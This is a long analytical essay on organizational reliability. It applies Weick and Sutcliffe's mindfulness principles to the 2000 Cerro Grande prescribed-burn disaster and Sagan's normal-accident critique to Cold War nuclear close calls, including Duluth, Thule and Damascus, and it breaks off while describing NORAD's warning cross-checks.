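Everyone has to simplify to get work done. Weick and Sutcliffe's second principle, reluctance to simplify, is that people should do it deliberately and keep track of details that might prove fatal. The planners at Bandelier had reduced the slope, fuel, weather and neighbouring land to a single score for the burn's complexity. The correct worksheet used ratings of 1, 3 and 5 for each item, but the copy on the Park Service's website used 1, 2 and 3. The board guessed that a contractor had retyped the numbers wrongly or that software had renumbered them. Five federal agencies had access to the page, and nobody had reported the mistake. Powell used the posted scale and got 87, which meant low to moderate complexity. The same judgments on the correct scale came to 137, which meant moderate to high complexity.

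If the worksheet multiplied each rating by a weight and added up the results, even a burn with the worst rating on every item would have scored only 111 on the website's version, below the 137 that this burn should have received. Changing the ratings from 1, 2, 3 to the correct 1, 3, 5 turns each rating *r* into 2*r* − 1, so a total of *S* on the wrong scale becomes 2*S* − *W* on the right one, where *W* is the sum of the weights. This burn's totals were 87 on the wrong scale and 137 on the right one, so *W* = 2 × 87 − 137 = 37. The wrong scale therefore ran from 37 to 111, and the right one from 37 to 185.

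Reluctance to simplify would have meant checking the score against other evidence and recalculating it on the day. Park Service policy did not require a new rating, and nobody made one. The staff had shown some of this reluctance earlier, when two senior colleagues used their own judgment to help raise the rating from low to moderate. Weick and Sutcliffe add that the test burn could have served as another check, but that people find it hard to see reasons to stop when twenty of them are ready to start. They also believe that the right score would have brought more firefighters and a better-qualified burn boss. The board agreed about the firefighters, but noted that no rule at the time tied staffing or the boss's qualifications to the score.

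Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to the front line so that people can make small corrections as they go. On Friday morning, the dispatchers would release a fresh crew only if the park declared the fire escaped, while the park's staff wanted the crew in order to stop it from escaping. *Fire Management* (Hill, 2000), testimony to Congress by an official of its audit office, traced this dispute to the agencies' policies, which had no standard definition of backup resources or of when crews could call on them. Powell said he had confirmed before lighting the fire that two crews and a helicopter could arrive within four hours, but help took between seven and nine. Under this principle, the dispatchers would have asked how the six people on the mountain were coping, and the agencies would have agreed on the definition beforehand. Gleason's advice was to deal with the fire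 first and the money later.

Commitment to resilience is based on the assumption that errors will happen anyway. An organization needs spare capacity, varied skills and practice at improvising, so that an error doesn't disable it. The crew at Cerro Grande had very little spare capacity. They had been on duty since seven on Thursday morning and had climbed the mountain several times with heavy equipment, taking 90 minutes each time. Some worked for 30 to 35 hours, although the guideline was eight hours' rest after sixteen hours' work. When the fire crossed the line on the east side, nearly all of them had to deal with it, and nobody was left to watch the lower edge. A resilient operation would have had a rested crew standing by. The park's fire manager and a dispatcher did improvise well when they got round the rules by ordering a crew for a wildfire elsewhere and diverting it to Cerro Grande,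 but they did this more than four hours after Powell's first call.

Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe argue that the dispatcher deferred to authority rather than to expertise when he waited for his supervisor, because Powell was at the fire and knew far more about it. The official inquiries found similar cases. The superintendent who approved the burn plan admitted to Hill's team that he lacked the technical knowledge to analyse it. Two people on the mountain held a higher burn-boss qualification than Powell, who stayed in charge until ten the next morning. Weick and Sutcliffe also raise the remote possibility that people deferred too much to Gleason. He was so respected that others may have stopped trusting their own impressions, assuming he would have noticed anything important.

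### What the authors mean by anticipation

Weick and Sutcliffe group the first three principles under anticipation and the last two under containment. The first label is confusing because Wildavsky had used "anticipation" for prediction and prevention, whereas Weick and Sutcliffe mostly mean noticing "the unexpected in the making" and halting it. A crew that takes a stubborn edge seriously has detected a failure that has already begun, without having foreseen it.

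Reluctance to simplify is a partial exception. Correcting the complexity score before the burn would have been foresight, because it would have put more people on the mountain before anything went wrong. The plan also showed some foresight, since it allowed for an escape and named the aircraft and crews that would respond. Detection was fairly prompt too. By about ten on Thursday evening Powell had seen the fire moving faster than expected, and five hours later he was on the telephone. Containment failed, so the fire illustrates the last two principles better than the first three.

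The fifth process in the 1999 paper was "underspecification of structures", which Weick and Sutcliffe later reframed as deference to expertise. The first edition of the book, in 2001, turned the processes into advice for managers. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from that edition, gives an example from the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, where people remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail.

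The 2007 edition opens with the Cerro Grande fire. In the third edition, Weick and Sutcliffe replaced the fire with Washington Mutual, an American bank that regulators seized in 2008 after it had lent heavily to risky borrowers. They also gave each principle its own chapter and warned readers against treating the five as a checklist. The new case suits the theory less well, because people at the bank noticed the danger and its leaders overruled them. In 2003, compliance staff reviewed 270 loans from a lender the bank had bought and judged 40% of them unacceptable because of a critical error. Weick and Sutcliffe call this an early weak signal, but it does not seem weak. The chief risk officer later warned the bank's executives in writing and resigned after the warning had no effect.

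### Signals picked out afterwards

Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, observes that warning signs become "painfully clear in hindsight". Weick and Sutcliffe chose their signals at Cerro Grande knowing how the fire had ended, and the board also recorded plenty of reassuring signs. At least three snowstorms had crossed the site between mid-March and mid-April, and one left 16 inches of snow. A quarter of an inch of precipitation had fallen four days before the burn, and an official index of fire danger had dropped sharply. The region's alert level did not restrict burning. The Weather Service confirmed its forecast twenty minutes before the test fire, which then behaved as expected. A mindful burn boss would have had to weigh all of this against four fires that had escaped elsewhere.

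One of the signals may not have reached the crew. Weick and Sutcliffe report that neighbouring agencies were nervous about the burn. Hill found that these agencies did not pass on their concerns before the fire, including the Forest Service's decision that same day to stop its own burning nearby. According to the board's chronology, a dispatcher did mention the Forest Service's decision to Powell that afternoon, but the worry it records is about sending the public mixed messages.

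The telephone call at three in the morning is also disputed. The dispatcher told the board that Powell had only reported on the fire and said he intended to order a crew and a helicopter later in the morning. The board could not settle who was right, though it concluded that Powell had conveyed no sense of urgency. Weick and Sutcliffe mention the argument about urgency but treat the dispatcher's refusal as fact. If the dispatcher's version is correct, the call gave him very little to respond to.

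It is doubtful that the inch-wide band of fire was even the source of the disaster. The board thought that the fire most plausibly reached Los Alamos from the west side of the burn, opposite the band, where crews had lit more fire on Saturday as part of the suppression effort. The trouble on the east side contributed indirectly, because it led Gleason to declare a wildfire and adopt tactics that required more burning. According to Hill, Gleason later recognized that burning on the west side was a tactical error, and said that he wouldn't have done it with better information about Sunday's wind. The alternative was to cut firebreaks with chainsaws and bulldozers, but park staff rejected it because policy required them to limit damage to the land.

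The board lists extreme, unpredicted winds among the main causes, but it also records that forecasters had issued a red flag warning, the official alert for dangerous fire weather, for high westerly winds on both Saturday and Sunday. The decision that probably did the most harm went ahead despite this warning. The warning may not have conveyed how strong the wind would be, but heeding an official alert takes no special sensitivity to weak signals.

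Official opinion of the staff also shifted. The first investigation, which the National Park Service published as *Cerro Grande Fire* two weeks after the burn began, found the burn plan inadequate. Nine months later, the board found errors of judgment but no breach of policy, and concluded that the staff's actions were not "unreasonable in light of the information they had prior to the burn." Weick and Sutcliffe quote this finding with approval, and their notes to *Managing the Unexpected* describe the fire as the failure of a system, not of an individual. It would therefore be unfair to accuse them of using hindsight to blame Powell.

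Weick and Sutcliffe also answer the objection directly in their 2015 edition. They concede that their analysis of the bank may look like shooting fish in a barrel, but reply that real events come without labels and that the five principles create the barrel by marking out the kinds of event that deserve attention. This reasonably explains what the principles are for, but it doesn't show that people who followed them would have picked out the signs that mattered and ignored the rest. Showing that would require comparing Cerro Grande with burns that had similar signs and ended well. There may be many of these, since Hill testified that federal agencies carry out hundreds of prescribed burns a year, nearly all without incident.

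### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that one burn in 200 will escape unless someone intervenes, and that a stubborn edge appears in 90% of those burns and 10% of the others. Out of 2,000 burns, ten will escape without intervention, and nine of those will have a stubborn edge. Another 199 of the 1,990 safe burns will have one too. A burn boss who sees a stubborn edge therefore faces a 9 in 208 chance of an escape, or about 4%. Even with quite a good sign like this, a strong response will be unnecessary about 96% of the time.

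As with halts on a flight deck, the response may still be worthwhile if it always works and does less than about a twenty-third of the harm an escape would do. Calling out a relief crew almost certainly falls below that limit, but cancelling the burn might not, because it leaves the dead wood in place to feed a worse fire later. After Cerro Grande, the interior secretary suspended prescribed burning, and Government Executive's *Report exonerates Park Service employees involved in New Mexico fire* (2001) reports that the suspension lasted until the following May. A halt of that length after every faint sign would end prescribed burning.

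The calculation also supports Weick and Sutcliffe's point that small failures matter most when they accumulate. A second sign, equally informative and independent of the first, raises the chance of an escape from 4% to 29%, and a third raises it to 79%. Real signs are rarely independent, since the same dry grass can keep an edge burning and wear out a crew, so the true probability would rise more slowly. Counting signs is still a better guide than judging each one alone, and someone has to keep track of them all.

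False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm. In 2004, Washington Mutual's risk officer wrote to staff that there had been so many warnings of a housing bubble that everyone now tended to ignore them. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, treats this as a design problem. An alarm that is too sensitive annoys people until they switch it off, and one that is not sensitive enough leaves them too little time to respond. She recommends setting the threshold in advance, based on how frequent and severe the danger is, how people respond given the alarm's past record, and how much good they can do in the time it gives them. Choosing the threshold also requires a value judgment about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one disaster.

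Paté-Cornell's students applied this kind of analysis to an airliner whose wing flaps sometimes dropped on one side in flight because of rare maintenance errors. The fault had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. The students calculated the probability that it would happen during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. This was a strong response to a weak signal, based on reasoning that people could check beforehand. But the students already knew which fault to study and what harm it could do. For a failure that nobody has imagined, there is no frequency to put into the calculation, and Paté-Cornell accepts that the designers of a warning system have to know where to look.

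Weick and Sutcliffe begin the 2015 edition by asking which breakdowns are serious, but they call the answer "hazy" and offer no threshold. Their most practical suggestion is that people spell out the mistakes they most want to avoid, so that signs pointing towards those mistakes get more attention. Like the case for lifeboats, this requires people to foresee outcomes. Weick and Sutcliffe also advise people to notice what they take for granted. The team at Cerro Grande expected a capable crew, a responsive dispatcher and backup on call, and by three in the morning there was reason to doubt each of these.

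Weick also thought that people notice more when they have more ways to respond. In *Sense and Reliability* (2003), an interview with Coutu, he said that doctors in Colorado began to recognize child abuse only after social workers joined their teams, because until then the doctors wouldn't have known what to do about it. This is a good reason to give a crew more options, but it doesn't help the crew choose between signals.

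The advice on when to act is mixed. Weick told Coutu that organizations must act at the earliest sign of danger, and that in a crisis leaders "have to act in order to think". But in a short article that shares its title with their book *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe warn managers against rushing into a decision before they fully understand the situation. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the early action takes few resources and is easy to undo, but Weick and Sutcliffe leave that to the reader's judgment. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues more broadly that research on these organizations simplifies the processes that undermine its own recommendations.

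The fire suggests a rule that no crew may leave until its replacement is confirmed. Following this rule doesn't depend on reading signals correctly. At midnight, anyone could see that six tired people had no relief on the way, even without knowing why the edge kept burning. The rule would have made Powell seek relief then, three hours before he telephoned. On most burns the extra crew would turn out to be unnecessary, at the cost of some wages. But because the rule protects the crew's reserves, it would help against many causes of trouble, including some that nobody had listed. It would have been most useful before the fire was lit, when Powell could still have called off the burn. A sailor can send an approaching jet round again, but by midnight the crew at Cerro Grande had no equally safe way to stop.

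## Nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis and at Thule

A false alarm on a flight deck usually delays work by a few minutes, but one in a nuclear force on alert can start a catastrophe, because the planned response to a sign of attack may be to launch. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested high-reliability theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which draws heavily on formerly secret records. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, presents the book as a challenge to the optimism encouraged by an apparently excellent safety record. No American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a long series of close calls.

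### How Sagan set up the test

Both theories allow for long periods without a serious accident, so almost fifty years without an accidental nuclear explosion could not settle the argument between them. Sagan instead worked out how each theory would expect an organization to behave from day to day, then searched the records to see which expectations held. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces the full list of these expectations.

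| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Overlapping parts and checks make the whole more reliable than its parts | Backups add complexity, obscure what is going on and encourage risk-taking |
| Decisions and culture | People close to the trouble decide quickly, and a shared culture keeps their decisions consistent | Complexity calls for local decisions and tight coupling for central ones, and strict military discipline conflicts with democratic values |
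| Learning | Organizations learn from accidents, and from drills and simulations | People deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite history, and nobody can train for what nobody has imagined |

Sagan regarded American nuclear weapons as a favourable case for high-reliability theory. Everyone involved knew what an accident could do, money was plentiful, and the military could select, isolate and drill its people to a degree that few employers can. If the theory failed under these conditions, it would probably do no better elsewhere. Sagan used similar reasoning in *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a debate about the spread of nuclear weapons. He called the United States "a tough test" of his own pessimism because it had a professional military under strong civilian control.

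Robertson's review, *The Limits of Safety*, lists the cases as the Cuban missile crisis, the warning system that followed it, the crash of a bomber at Thule, and a 1973 alert that shows how much the military had learned. Robertson also credits Sagan with choosing some of the more bizarre events in the history of these weapons. That makes the book readable, but its selection of cases is biased in the opposite direction from the carrier studies. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, while Sagan searched the archives for trouble. His incidents can show that a safeguard failed in a particular way, but not how often similar safeguards worked.

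### Safety rules on the first day of the alert

On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. A few hours earlier, air defence commanders had ordered interceptors, the fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, to scatter to other airfields where a surprise attack was less likely to destroy them. Many of the interceptors carried nuclear missiles designed to explode among the bombers.

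The best source for what followed is *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a declassified official history that McMullen, Volan and colleagues wrote soon after the event. The American military's readiness scale, DEFCON, runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. Safety rules banned flights with one type of nuclear missile until DEFCON 1 and with another until DEFCON 3. The order to scatter came at DEFCON 5, when both bans still applied.

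In one division in the western United States, the staff saw the contradiction immediately and were reluctant to send the aircraft. The vice commander asked regional headquarters for clarification. After a discussion, the aircraft left, the first 59 minutes after the order. The division's nuclear safety officer later wrote that the aircraft had flown fully armed with no safety pins installed, and that a pilot could have caused a full nuclear explosion "by an inadvertent act."

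In this case, someone had foreseen the danger and written a rule against it. The right people noticed the breach before take-off and reported it to their superiors. The flights went ahead anyway because commanders cared more about saving the interceptors from a possible attack. That may have been a reasonable choice, but it fits normal accident theory's prediction about leaders better than high-reliability theory's.

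The same history also contains evidence for high-reliability theory. At Williams Air Force Base in Arizona, a civilian contractor handling fuel for armed aircraft spilled at least 15 gallons under his own truck, then climbed in to start the engine. People nearby grabbed him by the collar and pulled him out, and fire engines already on hand dealt with the spill. Around the Great Lakes, the historians found only one aircraft accident directly due to the emergency, a minor one, and a visiting inspection team found nothing wrong with how crews handled the weapons.

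### The intruder at Duluth

At around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. The guard fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. In Sagan's account, a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the klaxon that ordered interceptors to take off instead. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts while DEFCON 3 was in force, so they believed that war had begun. They started the engines of their single-seat, nuclear-armed F-106s.

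In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan described how the false alarm ended. An officer at Volk telephoned Duluth to confirm the attack, learned there was none, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. Investigators decided the intruder was probably a bear.

McMullen and colleagues give a different account, in which the klaxon went off at Duluth itself, where the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal. The squadron sent out its alert aircraft as a precaution, then recalled them before they left the ground. The historians mention neither Volk nor bad wiring, and they report that the Air Force later changed the klaxon system at Duluth. Beach (2014), who checked the popular story, considers it a mistake to put the bear and the scramble at the same airfield, but the official history puts both at Duluth.

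Both versions may be partly right. Some of the squadron's aircraft had moved to Volk two days earlier, and pilot Dan Barry remembered waiting on the tarmac there, "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles." But the cause still matters. If Sagan is right, the wiring had a hidden fault that a single test of the sabotage alarm would have exposed. If the official history is right, the equipment worked and the crews faced an ambiguous signal. They then had no safe choice, whereas a sailor who waves off a landing usually does. If the attack was real, aircraft that waited for confirmation might be destroyed on the ground, and if it wasn't, taking off put nuclear weapons in the air needlessly.

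Planners had foreseen sabotage, which is why the alarm existed, but not that an alarm about a fence could launch interceptors. The guard responded strongly to a weak signal, as Weick and Sutcliffe would later recommend. The alarm network then passed that response to pilots many miles away who could not judge the signal for themselves. The guard's vigilance thus created a danger, which a vigilant officer removed by checking before believing the klaxon.

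The officer had only minutes to stop the aircraft. In a test that August, the same squadron had needed nineteen minutes just to get every pilot into a seat, although its aircraft were supposed to be airborne in fifteen. A similar delay that night would have given the officer more time. The telephone call may also have depended on a single line, since most of the temporary bases had only one ordinary line to their headquarters. The Air Force was still looking for enough control tower staff to run these bases around the clock, which may explain why it took a car to stop the aircraft.

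### A scheduled launch and a missile that wasn't there

About six hours after the alarm at Duluth, the Air Force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg in California. It carried a test vehicle instead of a warhead, and the launch had been scheduled before the crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account, in which crews began fitting nuclear warheads to the surrounding missiles at the start of the alert but left this one as it was. The Air Force then launched it at four in the morning without any further order from political leaders in Washington, who didn't know about the launch.

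Soviet officers who saw a missile rise from a base that was arming for war might have concluded that the United States was attacking. Michael Krepon, who wrote the post, points out that the Soviet Union fortunately had no warning satellite in orbit. He could only guess why the base commander went ahead with the launch. The commander may not have realized how it could look to the Soviets, or he may have wanted to send Moscow a message.

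Nobody noticed anything wrong at Vandenberg because everything went according to plan. Sailors on a carrier listen for breaks in the routine, but at Vandenberg the crisis had made the routine itself dangerous. Catching this would have taken only a little foresight. When the alert began, someone could have listed the scheduled activities that the Soviets might mistake for an attack, such as missile tests and flights near their border, and postponed them.

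The next false alarm came from a radar used as an emergency measure. American missile-warning radars faced north because planners expected an attack over the Arctic. JFKCountercoup's *The Role of the Morristown* (2012) summarizes Sagan's account of Operation Falling Leaves, which used a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, to watch for missiles from Cuba. McMullen and colleagues show that the project was hurried, since the Air Force also wanted to use a radar in Alabama and was still arranging on 26 October to modify it to detect missiles.

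On the morning of 28 October, the Moorestown operators reported a missile on its way to Florida. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, they warned that it would hit Tampa at 9.02. In fact, a tape simulating an attack had been running just as a satellite appeared on their instruments. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* adds that the satellite had come over the horizon in the direction of Cuba. The tape and the satellite were each harmless, and only their coincidence made them convincing, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

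Two things that should have exposed the mistake were missing. According to a list of such mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan where accounts differ, the overlapping radars were not working at the time. The office that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites had been busy with other work since the crisis began. The operators found the error quickly, and there was no explosion at 9.02. But waiting to see whether Tampa survived was a tolerable check only because they had reported a single missile. With hundreds on the screen, commanders would have been under great pressure to act before any could land.

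Simulation, which high-reliability theorists recommend, was one of the two causes of the false alarm at Moorestown, and a training tape caused another false alarm in 1979. Simulation is still worthwhile, but crews need to run it on equipment that can't feed the real warning system. JFKCountercoup, drawing on Sagan's research, reports that radar crews also almost misidentified an American test missile launched from Florida. Nobody had stopped the missile tests there or at Vandenberg.

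### The U-2 over Siberia

On 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole. On the way back he made a navigational error and headed for Siberia. The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole* describes how the crew of a rescue aircraft waiting for him found out. They saw the sky begin to lighten and asked whether he could see the sunrise. He couldn't, so he had to be a long way west of his route, where the sun rises later.

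ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* reports that Maultsby's second clue was a faint radio station playing balalaika music, with people talking in Russian. Soviet fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot him down. Radar operators in Alaska could follow the chase. Maultsby turned east, and two American F-102 interceptors took off to bring him home.

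The Air Force had sent a rescue aircraft in case the U-2 was lost, but nobody had planned to check the U-2's position by the sunrise. This is a good example of detection without foresight, because the rescue crew did not need to know how Maultsby had gone wrong, only that what he saw was inconsistent with where he was supposed to be. They detected the error too late to keep him out of Soviet airspace but in time to help get him back. The news reached the president more slowly. Vanity Fair puts the telephone call to Kennedy at 1.45 that afternoon, when the defence secretary could say only that a U-2 was missing and might have strayed over Soviet territory.

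The rescue was itself dangerous because the F-102s carried nuclear missiles. Crews had loaded them in place of conventional ones when the alert rose to DEFCON 3 earlier that week, which made sense against a fleet of Soviet bombers. But it left the two pilots sent to protect a lost colleague with only nuclear missiles to fire if they met the Soviet fighters. Nobody seems to have considered that possibility when changing the weapons. The two sides never met, so no harm resulted.

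In three of these incidents, people caught the mistake using information from outside the faulty part of the system. The officer at Volk rang Duluth, which gave him a check that a second klaxon on the same wiring could not have provided. The rescue crew looked at the sky, and at Moorestown the predicted impact time of 9.02 passed without a detonation.

### The bomber over Thule

The Air Force had tried to provide this kind of outside check for its most important radar, at Thule in northern Greenland, which was meant to give early warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If they lost contact with it, commanders in the United States could not tell whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the base or a cable had failed. So from 1961, a B-52 bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circled above Thule. MiGFlug's *Thule 1968* describes the bomber flying a figure of eight at 35,000 feet, from which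 the crew could see whether the radar was still standing.

A bomber near Thule helped resolve at least one false alarm. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list includes a night in November 1961 when bomber headquarters simultaneously lost every link to the warning radars and to the air defence command. Since the lines were supposed to be independent, an attack seemed a likely explanation, and bomber crews across the country started their engines. A B-52 near Thule then radioed the base and reported that all was well. The lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

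On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of the bomber on this duty after a crew member put foam cushions over a heating vent. The crew could not put it out and ejected. One of them, Leonard Svitenko, died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) reports that more than 700 specialists, helped by about 1,200 Danish and local workers, worked on the cleanup until September. They scraped five inches off the blackened ice and shipped more than 550,000 gallons of radioactive waste to the United States. Officials thought they had recovered 90% of the plutonium.

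Sagan was most interested in what would have happened if the bomber had crashed into the radar. The radar's link would have gone dead, and the bomber's crew could not have explained why. If one of the bombs had also produced even a small nuclear explosion, sensors near the base might have correctly reported it. Commanders would then have had three apparent signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by a fire that started in the bomber's cushions.

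Suppose, for illustration, that the link fails innocently on one day in 100 and that the bomber loses contact for an unrelated reason on one day in 1,000. Both would happen on the same day about once in 100,000 days, or 274 years. Now suppose that the bomber also crashes into the base on one day in 20,000, silencing both channels. That adds five days in every 100,000 on which both go silent, so the safeguard itself would cause five out of six such days. A commander who thought the two channels were independent would underestimate the chance of both going silent innocently by a factor of six.

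The bomber still looks useful on these numbers. It reduces the days on which commanders would face an unexplained silence from 1,000 in 100,000 to six. False alarms become much rarer, but the remaining ones are more convincing. Whether the bomber is worthwhile depends on what commanders do when they are convinced, and on the other drawbacks of keeping hydrogen bombs in the air. According to MiGFlug, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had tried to cut the flights in 1966, partly because the radar was working well by then.

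Wentworth heard from a friend who had worked at Thule that the crash did set off a false report. In this second-hand account, the bomber damaged the cable of the system for reporting nuclear explosions, and bomber headquarters briefly believed the base had been hit. The account also includes an unauthorized passenger and secretly recorded telephone calls, and it is too weak to rely on.

Planners had foreseen that the link could be lost, but apparently not that the monitoring aircraft could cause the loss. The crew noticed the fire soon enough for most of them to survive, but not soon enough to save the aircraft. It was luck that the aircraft crashed far enough from the base to prevent the confusion Sagan described. The bombs' designers, however, had tried to ensure that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives would not cause a nuclear one, whatever set it off. This protection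 worked in a fire that nobody had predicted.

After the crash, the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about accidents that might look like an attack. The agreement gives both sides another source of information without more armed flights, but it doesn't help a commander in the first few minutes.

### When backups make matters worse

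Sagan agreed with Perrow that backups can make a system more complex, and argued that they can also hide faults and tempt people to take risks. Thule illustrates the added complexity, and the Colorado relay station illustrates the hidden faults. The lines through the station looked like several independent routes until they all failed together, which showed that they were a single route.

Backups can also hide faults by taking over so smoothly that the people in charge never learn how close they are to the last safeguard. Borrie describes a bomber that dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. One bomb began its detonation sequence, and after the other safety systems had failed, a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. An organization that counts such an event as a success for redundancy, and doesn't ask why the other systems failed, fails to learn from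 it.

Sagan later called this "the problem of redundancy problem" and named three ways it arises. In common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards. In social shirking, each person relies on someone else to do the checking. In overcompensation, people who feel better protected take more risks. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan gives an example of shirking from 2007, when a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear missiles across the United States because everyone assumed that somebody else had checked them.

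After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* applied the argument to this proposal. More guards should catch more intruders, but any guard might help a thief, and an insider who knows the routines may be more dangerous than an intruder. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, the chance that a force of *n* guards includes at least one who would is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 2% for 20 guards and 9.5% for 100.

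Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force as it grew and found support for two of the three mechanisms. The simulation shows that the effect can happen, but not how large it is at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought that extra guards could also damage morale, and cited interviews suggesting that such harm had occurred at some American plants. But Bunn argued, and Sagan accepted, that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards does no good.

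Redundant checks are worth having even when their errors aren't independent, as with the dozen people listening on a carrier's radio channel. Sagan's cases give organizations a reason to ask where each check gets its information and whether the check could itself cause the event it is meant to reveal. Asking these questions is a form of hazard analysis, so an organization that relies on backups to catch unforeseen failures still has to anticipate how the backups themselves could go wrong.

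### How interests, blame and secrecy hide failures

Perrow's theory is mainly about the structure of technology, and Sagan added politics to it. *More Will Be Worse* describes large organizations as collections of groups whose interests may differ from those of the leadership or the country. Members of these organizations also search for trouble selectively, in the places where training and past experience have taught them to look. The radars that all faced north are a fair example of this selective search.

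Conflicting interests can stop an organization from acting on a danger that its experts have already found. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which was responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons, wanted better safety devices in existing warheads. According to Borrie, the Air Force resisted in the 1970s because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The government also kept ageing Titan missiles, which used dangerous liquid fuel, in service longer than was safe because they were useful in arms negotiations. People who expect such resistance have less reason to look for other faults. The cost of a repair also gives those who would have to pay for it a reason to doubt that the fault exists.

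Blaming a person diverts attention from the system. In September 1980, a 21-year-old repairman at a Titan silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile. As fuel vapour filled the silo, senior officers at headquarters overruled the local commander's plan to open the hatch and let it out, and sent in two mechanics instead. One of them, David Livingston, switched on a fan, and a spark set off the explosion that killed him. As Sagan recounts in The American Scholar, the Air Force then said nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan. The other mechanic, Jeff Kennedy, disputed this.

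Headquarters kept the hatch shut because an explosion might otherwise have thrown out the warhead. The warhead landed 200 yards away anyway and did not detonate. But if the accident was Livingston's fault, nobody had to examine the missile's design or the decision to overrule the people on the spot. People also learn to keep quiet when they see others blamed. Carrier officers avoided this by not punishing sailors for mistaken alarms. Without that protection, an organization will hear about its close calls late or not at all.

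Secrecy keeps evidence about accidents from the people who could interpret it. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2014) reports that the Air Force eventually stopped telling the Sandia engineers about all the accidents, so misinformation spread even among people with security clearances. A single dropped bomb or electrical fault may look like bad luck to someone who hasn't seen enough other reports to notice that the same part is involved in several.

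Secrecy leaves people uninformed during an emergency. When the western air division dispersed its interceptors in 1962, only two or three people at its headquarters knew the true situation. Officers in the section that dealt with interceptors first learned of the dispersal when they heard the jets taking off, and weren't sure whether the radars had detected an attack. Secrecy also delays learning for decades. The National Security Archive describes the Thule bomber's monitoring mission as secret. The Danish prime minister's private assurances, which had encouraged American nuclear deployments in Greenland, were also secret. The records of Maultsby's flight were still top secret 46 years later, when the National Security Archive (2008) published documents about it.

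Some of this secrecy was necessary, because an enemy who knew how the alert system failed could exploit the failures. But keeping that information from an enemy didn't require hiding accidents from the government's own safety engineers.

Sagan argued that an isolated and intensely disciplined culture can encourage excessive loyalty, contempt for outside experts and the concealment of problems that might embarrass the institution. Discipline also leaves less time to question an alarm. At Volk, the better the pilots had learned to obey the klaxon, the less time the officer had to find out that the alarm was false. The military was less disciplined than its reputation suggests, however. Borrie notes that Sagan's research uncovered many cases of drinking, drug abuse and mental illness among people who worked with nuclear weapons.

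The pessimistic prediction about learning is too strong if it means that such organizations never learn. Sandia's engineers eventually persuaded senior Pentagon officials to install new safety devices. After Damascus and other accidents, the military adopted solid fuel, explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and circuits designed to keep a warhead from detonating in a fire or a fall. But these changes took years of persistence by the engineers and, in part, further accidents.

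In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and that the problems he had found "were not the product of incompetent organizations." But he objected to the confidence people drew from the outcome. He argued that anyone who predicts that nuclear weapons will stay safe indefinitely should have to prove it without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed."

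## Later nuclear errors and the dispute over what close calls prove

The records leave plenty of room to argue about why the false alarms of October 1962 ended well. Two later failures at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, are better documented. In November 1979, and again in June 1980, its computers falsely indicated a mass Soviet missile attack. Each time, duty officers recognized the mistake within minutes. These recoveries could support high-reliability theory, or they could be a sign that the next false alarm may end differently.

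### How NORAD checked a warning

NORAD relied on satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars that then tracked the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes this cross-check as fundamental to the design. NORAD analysed the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and sent the results to the Pentagon, a reserve command post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to these posts, so a duty officer at SAC could compare NORAD's version of events with the sensor data.

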